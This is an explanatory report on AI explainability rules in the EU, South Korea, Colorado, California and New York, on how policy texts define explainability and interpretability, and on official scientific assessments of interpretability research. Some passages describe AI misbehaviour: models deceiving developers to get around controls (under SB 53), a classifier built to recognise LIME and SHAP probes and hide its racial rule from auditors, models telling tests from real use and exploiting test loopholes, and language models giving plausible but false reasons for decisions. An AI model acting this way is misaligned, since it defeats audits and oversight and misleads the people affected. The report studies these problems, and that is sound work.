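The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Where the law allows such a decision, the person affected can give their own view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

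Neither article mentions an explanation of the decision. Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, lists one among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the regulation would effectively create a "right to explanation". They recognised that neural networks would be hard to explain, and saw this as an opportunity for computer scientists to design better methods. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that no such right existed. They read Article 15 as entitling people to a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before making any decision. The drafting history supported their case, because the European Parliament had voted in 2014 to include a right to explanation in the article on automated decisions,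 but negotiators kept it only in the recital.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in 2017, arguing that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person use their other rights, and that nobody can contest a refusal without knowing what it was based on. Nannini and colleagues were more sceptical of the law's practical value because the GDPR sets no minimum standard for the type or quality of explanation a company must give. They thought this offered people the illusion of a remedy.

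An EU directive of 1995 already gave people a right to know the "logic" involved in automated decisions, before the technology that made this wording contentious. At the time, a clerk could work out a credit score by adding up points from a table, so the company usually knew the logic and only had to disclose it.

### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice largely settled the dispute on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The court enforcing that decision then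 asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and what result it produced for them. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggested that a company could tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

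A bank can work this out from outside the model. In the earlier loan example, it would rerun the model with the applicant's utilisation figure corrected and tell her that her score would fall by 4. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed such explanations with Chris Russell in 2017, and saw it as an advantage that nobody has to open the black box. The method can still mislead, as in the earlier case where either of two bad factors triggers the same penalty.

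The requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" is harder to meet. A company can state these principles exactly if it uses a points table. If it uses a neural network, it can report how the output changes when the inputs change, but it may not be able to say accurately what principles the network used to combine those inputs. A post hoc explanation could give principles that are plausible but wrong.

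The judgment does not settle what a company should do in that position, because the dispute was about whether Dun & Bradstreet could protect its trade secrets. The judges ruled that a company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. They also ruled that a country cannot make a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access. In a case about an opaque model, judges would have to decide whether an account of its inputs and outputs is enough. If it isn't, the company could not lawfully use the model for such decisions. The CFPB took this position on American lenders in its 2022 circular.

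### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate provisions for the organisation that uses a high-risk system, the staff who oversee it and the people it affects. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring.

Under Article 13, the developer must make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", any features that help explain an output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and must be able to disregard the output or stop the system.

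Much of Articles 13 and 14 requires only that users can interpret a system's output correctly, as a nurse can interpret a thermometer without knowing how it works. A developer could meet those parts with test results, a guide to what a score means, and warnings about when the score is unreliable. The preamble goes further and says that users should be able to understand how the system works, but it doesn't specify in how much detail.

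Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation that made the decision must provide these, but it may be a customer of the developer with no access to the model's weights. It can describe its own procedure, for instance that a loan officer refused everyone below a certain score. An applicant who is told only that their score was too low learns little about the decision, but it is unclear whether the organisation must also explain the score.

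#### How the wording changed

The European Commission's 2021 proposal included versions of Articles 13 and 14 but no individual right to an explanation. The Parliament added one in June 2023. The final negotiations made several passages easier to comply with.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency to users (Article 13) | Parliament, 2023: developers use all available technical means, in line with the state of the art, to make outputs interpretable | The system is transparent enough for users to interpret its output |
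| Human oversight (Article 14) | Commission, 2021: overseers "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | Overseers "properly understand" the relevant ones |
| Individual explanation (Article 86) | Parliament, 2023: the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The Parliament's version of Article 13 would have required developers of high-risk systems to use a reliable method for reading a network's internals if someone had invented one. The final Act ties the law to research more loosely. Under Article 8, developers must meet all the high-risk requirements in light of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A regulator could use this to expect better explanations as methods improve, but a developer could also use it to excuse the lack of an explanation that no current method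 can provide.

Replacing "parameters" with "elements" may have been meant only to clarify the wording, since engineers use "parameters" for a model's weights and the Parliament probably meant the factors that affected a decision. But dropping the input data narrowed the right. Much of the negotiation took place in private, so the published drafts don't show whether anyone argued that complying with the Parliament's wording was technically impossible.

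#### When the duties apply

Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it in July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those used in hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

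Legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national enforcement authorities were not ready on time. The law firm Cooley also gives missing standards as the main reason. Neither mentions difficulty in explaining models, but the two problems may overlap, since the standards are supposed to specify how much transparency developers must provide.

Article 86 is in another chapter, and the amending regulation didn't postpone it, so it has formally applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then none of its systems is legally high-risk and nobody can use the right. A refused applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists. Many applicants won't know to ask, because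 the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved also starts in December 2027.

#### Explanations for the regulator

The 2026 amendments allow the Commission's AI Office to order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". This power may matter more for the study of model internals. It applies mainly to systems built by the same company as the general-purpose model inside them, and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A company that gives incomplete explanations during an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

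The regulation does not specify whether "we don't know why the model did that" would count as a complete explanation. But the office can appoint outside experts who, with enough access, could run their own tests or examine the model's internals instead of relying on the company's account.

#### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. These include writing technical documentation and, for the most capable models, running evaluations and taking measures against serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply.

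Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess the most capable models with state-of-the-art evaluations, such as question sets, simulated tasks and attempts to make the model misbehave, but the code does not commit them to interpretability research. Its list of possible safety measures does include something close to interpretability, emerging techniques for making a model's written reasoning transparent, but these involve reading what the model writes rather than studying its computations.

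A company can choose to use interpretability tools in its evaluations. If these tools became part of the state of the art, a company that ignored them might find it harder to show that its evaluations met the code's standard. The code has limited legal weight, which the European Union stressed in the 2026 regulation by removing the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act.

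### South Korea's exception for what is feasible

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, takes into account that some AI outputs may not be explainable. Article 3 sets out the principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Article 34 makes this a duty for companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which covers areas such as healthcare, hiring and loan screening. They must make and carry out a plan for explaining, as far as technically feasible, the system's final result, the main criteria used to reach it, and the training data in outline.

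The feasibility exception to this duty matters most for the main criteria, because a company can always state the result and can nearly always outline its training data. Even for the criteria, a bank using a neural network could compute attribution scores and list the inputs that scored highest, so it would be difficult to argue that no explanation at all was feasible.

The harder problem is that the Act doesn't settle whether "feasible" means feasible for the model a company chose or feasible with any suitable technology. Under the first reading, a company could reduce its duty by choosing a more opaque model. Under the second, an official could ask why a lender didn't use a simpler model that anyone can read.

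Enforcement is also light. The Act's largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and a company that gave a poor explanation would be fined only if it disobeyed an order to correct it. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the change to complaints that the law was too complex and burdensome, and to a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI. Governor Jared Polis had asked for amendments when he signed the original. In May 2026 he signed a narrower law, which drops the duties to manage risks and assess impacts but still requires companies to tell people about automated decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan's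 *A view from DC* (2026) notes that California's privacy rules on automated decisions start the same day, though they exclude many systems.

The 2024 law would have required companies to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires less. Within 30 days, the company must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the person what rights they have and how to ask for more information about the system and the data.

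One of those rights is to have a person review the decision, where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the system's output, but the company does not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. The drafters evidently thought a reviewer could learn the factors without seeing the weights. That is reasonable for a credit model with a few dozen named inputs, but less obviously so for a language model that reads a whole job application.

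Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new system to the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which was passed decades before lenders used neural networks. At least one similarity is deliberate, since Colorado lets a lender send its federal credit notice instead of a separate state one if the notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

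#### The return of "principal reasons"

The legislature left the details to the state's attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August and would restore the requirement to give principal reasons. A company would have to give them "with specificity". It could cite "credit score and length of employment", or even "health condition information", but not just its internal policies.

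These examples are as short as the sample reasons in the federal credit rules, and a company could produce them from a list of inputs. The draft was stricter about scores and inferences. If a landlord asked for double the deposit because of a risk score, the tenant would have to be told the score (82 out of 100 in the department's example) and the personal data behind it. The department also wanted developers to give customers instructions, "as appropriate", for finding the reasoning and main factors behind an output.

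Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, concluded that under Colorado's August draft, employers in the state could not use a hiring tool if its vendor could not supply the principal reasons for an individual result. Ogletree, another employment law firm, adds that employers would have to describe the role of any human reviewers. Colorado would thus hold a company responsible for being unable to explain an output, whereas South Korea accepts technical limits as an excuse.

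Businesses objected to the draft. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, argued that parts of it went beyond the statute and even the department's authority. The requirement to give people the principal reasons is open to that criticism, since the legislature left those reasons out of the list of what people must receive. But the legislature also said that the rules should ensure people get "meaningful and understandable information", which gives the department a good response.

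The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft contained constructive changes but still imposed "operationally infeasible" requirements, and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules come out. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible. An honest company with an imperfect notice therefore runs little risk at first.

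The lawsuit might also delay enforcement. In the spring, a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the old law, or any replacement passed in that session, until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

### The frontier-model laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law does not give individuals a right to an explanation.

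As with Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft, a developer can comply with the law through tests and documents, without interpretability research. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Interpretability researchers hope to detect such deception inside a model, and a tool that could do so would help developers notice these incidents. But the law does not require anyone to build or use one, and a developer won't report deception it doesn't notice.

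SB 53 could still require a company to do some interpretability work. If a developer promises in its framework to examine a model's internals before release, it must either do so or publish a revised framework with a justification. This gives a cautious company a reason to leave such promises out, especially if it isn't sure the methods will work on its next model.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 required developers to write a safety protocol and record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Repeating a test shows whether a model behaves the same way again, but not why. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and imposes no interpretability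 duty either.

### What legislators assumed

| Law | Who receives what | How to comply without studying a model's internals | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected: how the company used their data | Say which data counted and how a change would alter the result | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Users and overseers: enough to interpret outputs | Instructions, test results and warnings | December 2027 or August 2028 |
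| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Describe the procedure and the main reasons | August 2026, but possibly unusable until December 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Users and people affected: the result, main criteria and training data | List the main criteria as far as feasible | January 2026 |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The person affected: the decision and the system's role | A plain-language notice, with principal reasons if the final rules require them | January 2027 |
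| California's SB 53 | The public and the state: risk frameworks, model reports and incidents | Test the model's behaviour and publish documents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public and the state: safety plans and incidents | The same as in California | January 2027 |

The EU's expert group on AI wrote in its 2019 ethics guidelines that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such black boxes, the group recommended other measures, such as keeping records that auditors can check. Nannini and colleagues trace a path from those guidelines to the AI Act. In the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal, the Commission listed opacity among the features of AI that made regulation necessary, which suggests that it did not assume the problem had been solved.

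The Commission did, however, describe the proposal's requirements as already standard practice for many careful companies. This is some evidence that it thought compliance was technically possible. It is weak evidence of the Commission's views on interpretability, because the same claim covered data quality, record-keeping and accuracy, and because companies could meet Article 13 by providing good instructions.

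South Korea's exception is the clearest sign that legislators expected some explanations to be impossible. Lawmakers in California and New York avoided the problem by asking for tests and documents. The GDPR is the most ambiguous case. Its drafters kept the 1995 wording about "logic" and added a recital about explaining decisions, but they may never have considered a model whose developer didn't know its logic. Nannini and colleagues found that official policies on the subject often use coarse notions of explanation, partly because experts had not agreed on what counts as a valid explanation.

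Colorado's August draft comes closest to assuming that explanations are available, since a company that could not state the principal reasons for a decision would be breaking the rules. The assumption is reasonable for many credit models, because attribution methods can rank a short list of inputs, although different methods may rank them differently. It is much riskier for language models. An employer could prompt one for reasons why a candidate was rejected and paste the output into the notice. As in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment, the stated reasons might omit what had changed the decision. The notice would be specific and easy to read, and the regulator would have to test the model with altered applications to discover that it was false.

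## How official texts define and confuse the terms

Officials use "explainability" and "interpretability" for two different things: giving a person a reason for an output, and understanding the computation that produced it. Many policy documents define neither word, and the others give conflicting definitions. The main US framework for managing AI risks roughly reverses the meanings many researchers give the two words. A company or regulator could therefore accept the wrong kind of evidence, although this doesn't seem to have happened in any documented decision.

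### The 2023 survey of policy wording

Nannini and colleagues made the fullest study of the official wording. They collected documents from government and agency websites in the EU, the United States and Britain, and sorted them into communications (such as strategies), reports, regulations and technical standards. They used only the latest versions of documents from 2018 onwards, and ignored passages in which "explaining" meant one person justifying business conduct to another.

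The survey's appendix lists 32 documents besides standards. Seven are classed as regulations, but only three of those were law when the survey ended in February 2023: the GDPR, Britain's Data Protection Act and the US National AI Initiative Act. The survey therefore mostly describes how officials write in documents that have no legal force.

Nannini and colleagues read the documents for common themes, including transparency and trustworthiness, and compared these with research in computer science, human-computer interaction and ethics. They do not describe any coding rules or a check by a second reader. Their findings are informed judgements, and they do not say how many documents had each fault.

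One of the main complaints about the documents is that they rarely specify who an explanation is for. Many refer to "end-users", which could mean the people who operate an AI system or anyone who reads its explanations, including applicants, engineers and auditors. These people need different things. An applicant may want grounds to contest a decision, while an engineer wants to find a bug.

They also found that officials underestimated how immature explanation methods were. Researchers had concentrated on deep learning, but many organisations still relied on older kinds of model, so a company told to explain its system might find no suitable method. Existing methods were often inaccurate or easy to fool. People may also accept a bad explanation because it fits what they already believe.

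If the wording is vague, the company decides how good an explanation has to be. Nannini and colleagues feared that this would encourage "ethics-washing", with a company, for instance, describing its system in vague and flattering terms instead of telling a rejected applicant what she could do about the decision.

Some officials had been more careful. In 2020 Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which has separate parts for compliance staff, technical staff and managers. Nannini and colleagues call it the first comprehensive government report on the technical side of explainability.

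They made four recommendations:

- Policy documents should define their terms, the systems they cover and the purpose of an explanation.
- Rules should be flexible enough to allow for new methods but specific enough to enforce.
- Researchers should work on the kinds of explanation that policy needs, even if this does not make AI more efficient.
- Officials should prepare for generative models, whose explanations of their own answers may be false.

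The first is the easiest to follow, since it takes a drafter a few sentences. The second is much harder because a rule that names a method will become outdated, while one that asks only for a "meaningful" explanation lets the company decide what that means.

### Researchers disagree too

The research literature had no settled definition for drafters to copy. In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed papers on recommendation systems, which suggest things such as films or products and often tell the user why. CSET found that researchers described explainability and interpretability in varying ways and did not clearly separate them.

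The researchers tested their systems in five ways: case studies, comparisons with other systems, adjusting a system's settings, surveys, and trials in operation. CSET distinguishes tests of correctness, which check whether a system matches its designers' specification, from tests of effectiveness, which check whether it works as intended in the real world. Suppose a film service is designed to name the two past choices that most influenced each suggestion. A correctness test would check that it names the right two. An effectiveness test might check whether the explanations help people skip films they would dislike. The researchers strongly favoured tests of correctness.

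CSET warned that its results might not hold outside recommendation systems, and it studied published research because companies often keep their own tests private. But a literature study at MIT Lincoln Laboratory similarly found that the developers of most explainable AI systems had not validated them with people. A law that required companies to use an accepted explanation method could therefore mandate one that nobody had tested with the people it was meant to help.

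CSET advised governments to invest in standards for evaluating AI and in staff who can judge the evaluations. A shared definition would not be enough, because two laboratories could agree on what "explainable" means and still test for it differently.

### NIST's three versions

NIST, the US standards institute, published two papers on the subject in 2021. In one, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) argued that the two terms mean different things. An explanation accurately describes the mechanism that led to an output, usually for technical staff who want to improve the system. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals.

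He gives the example of a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow. The interpretation, which is what the driver needs, is that the car should go to a mechanic.

The distinction is useful, but many researchers use the labels in nearly the opposite way, with "interpretability" meaning the study of mechanisms and "explainability" meaning the reasons given to users.

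Five months later NIST published a second paper with a much looser definition. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) defined an explanation as "evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". Its first principle is that a system supplies an explanation, whether or not it is correct or intelligible. The other three are that the intended audience can understand the explanation, that the explanation accurately reflects how the system produced the output, and that the system operates only within the limits of its design and confidence.

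Broniatowski also co-authored this paper. Its definition counts a false account of a mechanism as an explanation, though one that fails the accuracy principle, while his own definition does not count it as an explanation. Someone who cites "NIST's definition" of an explanation without naming the paper could mean either. The survey by Nannini and colleagues adds to the confusion by swapping the two papers' report numbers.

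NIST went back to Broniatowski's distinction in its risk management framework. According to the framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what this means to the user. NIST is now revising the framework.

Companies that help others follow NIST's framework may not use its definitions. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, defines explainability as the ability to give understandable justifications for outputs, and interpretability as understanding a model's internal mechanics. On the same page, it tells customers that explainability supports compliance with the framework. A customer who understands "explainability" in NIST's sense would expect an account of how the system works but might receive only justifications for its outputs.

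### The international specification

ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, took a different approach by using "explainability" as an umbrella term (ISO/IEC, 2025). In January 2023 a British standards group brought together 20 experts from government and industry to discuss the definitions, and planned to send the results to the ISO/IEC committee responsible for AI. In September 2025 that committee published a technical specification, TS 6254. The specification acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and defines explainability to mean that a given audience can "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

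In a March 2025 draft, ISO/IEC counted either a "rationale" or a "justification" as an explanation if it was expressed in a form people can understand. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision. A justification is information sufficient to support the decision, whether or not the system used it.

A company that relied on the draft's definition alone could think it had explained a decision and still break the GDPR. Suppose a model refuses an applicant a loan because of her postcode, although her three missed payments would have been enough to refuse her. A notice citing the missed payments would count as an explanation under the draft because it gives a justification. It would probably not satisfy the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2025 that people are entitled to know the principles "actually applied" to their data.

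The same draft separates two meanings of "black box". A closed box is a system that gives outsiders only its outputs. An opaque box is one whose criteria and steps can't be understood from its structure or content. For example, a neural network with published weights is opaque but not closed. A simple points table that a company keeps on its own server is a closed box, even though outsiders could understand it if they saw it. Policy documents that criticize "black boxes" often don't specify which kind.

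### The definitions side by side

The EU AI Act defines neither term, so the table quotes its operative provisions. "Users" covers both people who work with a system and people affected by it.

| Text | Term | Meaning | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski, for NIST, April 2021 | Explanation | An accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output | Internals |
| The same paper | Interpretation | What the output means, given the system's purpose and the user's goals | Users |
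| Phillips and colleagues, for NIST, September 2021 | Explanation | Evidence or reasoning about an output or process | Both |
| NIST's risk framework, 2023 | Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation | Internals |
| The same framework | Interpretability | The meaning of the output in light of the system's purpose | Users |
| EU AI Act, Article 13, 2024 | "Interpret" | Organisations using a system can interpret its output and use it appropriately | Users |
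| EU AI Act, Article 86, 2024 | "Explanations" | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Users |
| ISO/IEC specification, 2025 | Explainability | A given audience can understand the reasons for the system's behaviour | Both |
| U.S. Congress, S. 3336, 2025 | Interpretability | How accurately people understand the way a model decides, and how its outputs respond to changed inputs | Both |
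| DARPA's AI Forge agenda, 2026 | Interpretability | The science of making AI systems' behaviour, decisions and impacts understandable | Both |

None of these texts limits "interpretability" to the study of a model's internals. NIST uses the word for what an output means to a user, and the two later American texts cover behaviour as well as mechanisms. An official's call for interpretability research is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that they want mechanistic interpretability.

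In S. 3336, sponsors Hassan and Banks would measure how "accurately" people understand a model, so a persuasive but false account would not count. DARPA's one-sentence definition does not require accuracy, though in its agenda DARPA asks for methods whose results researchers can verify.

ARI's 2025 guide defines interpretability as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a model's outputs, and suggests tax credits or preference in government purchasing for companies that can show they understand their models. If Congress adopted the idea, a company would have to study its model's internals to qualify under ARI's definition, but might qualify under DARPA's by analysing the model's behaviour from outside.

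### A study of internals in place of a reason

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and a rejected applicant asks for the main elements of the decision. The bank replies that the model's developer does leading interpretability research, and encloses a paper.

ARI's guide describes how Anthropic's researchers found a feature inside a model that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including indirect descriptions and mentions in different languages. When they strengthened the feature, the model produced text about the bridge whatever the user had asked. This is strong evidence of what one part of the network does, but the applicant could not learn from a similar finding about the bank's model whether a late payment or a short credit history had counted against her.

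The bank might try to do better by checking which features were active while the model read her application. But researchers' labels for features can be unreliable. ARI recounts a study of a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It responded to "stream", "send" and "store", but very often failed to respond to "short". A feature labelled "late payment" might similarly miss some late payments, and the bank's notice would then omit something the model had used.

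NIST uses the term "explainability" for work on a model's mechanisms, so compliance staff at a bank that has documented those mechanisms could easily make the mistake of assuming that they have also met a legal duty to explain.

### A good explanation mistaken for a safe model

Phillips and colleagues begin their paper with an author's father, who trusted his cancer treatment because his oncologist explained it well. They suggest that AI systems could support this kind of bedside manner by explaining their recommendations to doctors. But patients have other reasons to trust an oncologist, who has years of training and could lose their licence. A hospital that trusted an AI system mainly because its explanations were clear would have much weaker grounds for that trust.

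An experiment cited by Nannini and colleagues shows that explanations can mislead. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that labelled criminal defendants as high or low risk purely by race. They then tested it with LIME and SHAP, two popular post hoc methods that explain a model by observing how it responds to altered inputs. The altered inputs look slightly unnatural, so the researchers trained their system to recognise them and switch to a harmless rule. The explanations often pointed to an irrelevant factor instead of race, so an auditor who relied on them could have approved a racist model.

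Most developers, unlike Slack and colleagues, do not set out to deceive, but even an honest and accurate explanation of one decision reveals little about the next. The ISO/IEC draft calls such an explanation "local", and uses "global" for an account of how a model typically works. Neither kind is enough to establish that a model is safe, because safety often depends on what the model does in rare situations.

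Explanations can still improve safety by exposing faults. Broniatowski reproduces a well-known example in which LIME showed that a classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. If the explanation had highlighted the dog's ears instead, the engineers could not have concluded that the model was sound, because a sensible explanation is weaker evidence that a model works than a strange one is that it doesn't.

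### The case for broad definitions

A narrow definition can exclude useful work. DARPA's first AI Forge agenda puts the study of causal mechanisms under the same heading as research on failures that investigators must trace without access to a model's internals. If DARPA had defined interpretability as the study of internals, it would have needed another heading for the second kind of research, or might have left it out.

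ISO and IEC chose an umbrella term because regulators use different words for similar requirements, and the committee wanted its guidance to be useful whichever word a law contained. A company that must comply in several countries would probably prefer one catalogue of methods to a debate about vocabulary.

Many users also don't need an account of a model's internals. Broniatowski recommends giving people no more detail than they need to make a decision. A driver who was told to see a mechanic, for example, would be better off than one who received a log of fuel-flow readings. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that researchers who propose an explanation method should specify a task it helps people do better and how they expect people to use it. By that standard, a list of reasons that helps an applicant find an error in her credit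 file succeeds even if nobody knows how the network combined the reasons.

These are good arguments for covering several methods in one programme or standard, but they don't justify leaving out who the explanation is for or how to check that it is true. A drafter can use the broadest term and still specify both.

### Whether any decision went wrong

None of the studies of policy wording documents a decision that went wrong because someone confused the terms. Nannini and colleagues warned of ethics-washing but did not identify a company that had done it by confusing the terms. CSET predicted only that policies "may not be effective" if researchers understand and measure AI safety differently. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) complained that people often conflate the two ideas, and set out to measure each separately.

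The Austrian credit case that went to the Court of Justice comes closest to confusing research on a model's internals with the reasons for a decision, but that dispute was over trade secrets, and nobody in it made that mistake. The CFPB's 2022 warning to lenders about post hoc explanations shows that some officials also understood the difference.

The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. Most of the EU's transparency duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later, so regulators have had few chances to make this mistake under them. The mistake would also be hard to detect, since an applicant who receives a clear but false explanation has no obvious reason to complain.

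## What official scientific assessments say about the maturity of the research

Between May 2024 and July 2026, several government-backed panels of scientists assessed interpretability research and reached nearly the same conclusion each time, that researchers could explain some of what happens inside a model but could not reliably explain why it gave a particular output. By 2026, some AI companies had started using interpretability methods when they tested new models, but it was still unclear whether these methods found anything that simpler ones would have missed.

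### The interim report of May 2024

World leaders asked for the first assessment at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was the work of 75 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, provided the staff, but the writers had full control of the content. They synthesised existing research and ran no experiments.

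The report's summary describes techniques for explaining why a model produces any given output as "severely limited". The body of the report explains why. Researchers had published thousands of papers on how models work internally, and this research had sometimes helped people find weaknesses, such as a model's reliance on irrelevant features of its input. But a researcher who proposes an account of what a network is doing usually has no known correct answer to compare it with, so a wrong account can survive for a long time.

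Bengio and his co-authors called some of these wrong accounts "interpretability illusions". Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described a well-known example in 2021. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in a language model. In one collection of text, a neuron's top sentences might share an obvious theme, suggesting that the neuron detected it, but the same neuron's top sentences in another collection would share a different theme.

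The assessment's test of an interpretation was whether it helps with some other task, much like the test Sharkey and colleagues used later. By that test, interpretability tools did not consistently beat simpler techniques. Different methods for explaining the same output often disagreed, and no method could guarantee how a model would behave. The assessment described the tools' value for rigorous safety evaluations as a matter of debate.

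They also cited a survey of dozens of companies' explainability projects. Engineers had used the explanations while building their systems, but the projects rarely gave users the transparency policymakers hoped for.

### What changed in the later editions

The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. The report kept the phrase "severely limited" in its key findings, but added that researchers were "making some progress in addressing these limitations". The body of the interim report had already mentioned recent progress, so this was a smaller change than it looks. The 2025 report also listed questions on which researchers broadly agreed that advances would help, including how models work internally.

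They may have had sparse autoencoders in mind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, dates the use of this tool on models with billions of parameters to the middle of 2024. Anthropic published its study of the Golden Gate Bridge feature a few days after the interim report appeared. But finding millions of features in a large model falls far short of explaining its outputs, and according to the 2025 edition, the available methods still gave only a partial understanding. Six months later, the White House repeated the panel's finding in the AI Action Plan, writing that engineers often cannot explain a specific output.

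The report's team published two shorter updates in late 2025, the first on capabilities and the second on safeguards. The highlights of the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) include techniques such as watermarking AI-generated content, and the number of companies with a published safety framework, which had more than doubled in a year to at least 12.

The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. It drew on more than 100 experts, and a draft was sent to outside reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The report narrowed its subject to risks from the most capable models but still concluded that nobody could reliably explain a model's outputs. That sounds a little milder than the earlier "severely limited", but the earlier phrase describes the methods and the new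 one describes the result, so the change is only weak evidence that the writers had a higher opinion of the field. The report opened with seven notable developments since the previous edition, and none was an advance in interpretability.

One of the seven does affect the case for the research. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. If models recognise tests, repeated testing is less of a substitute for understanding how they work, and a way of examining their internals becomes more valuable even if the available methods have not improved.

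### The Singapore Consensus

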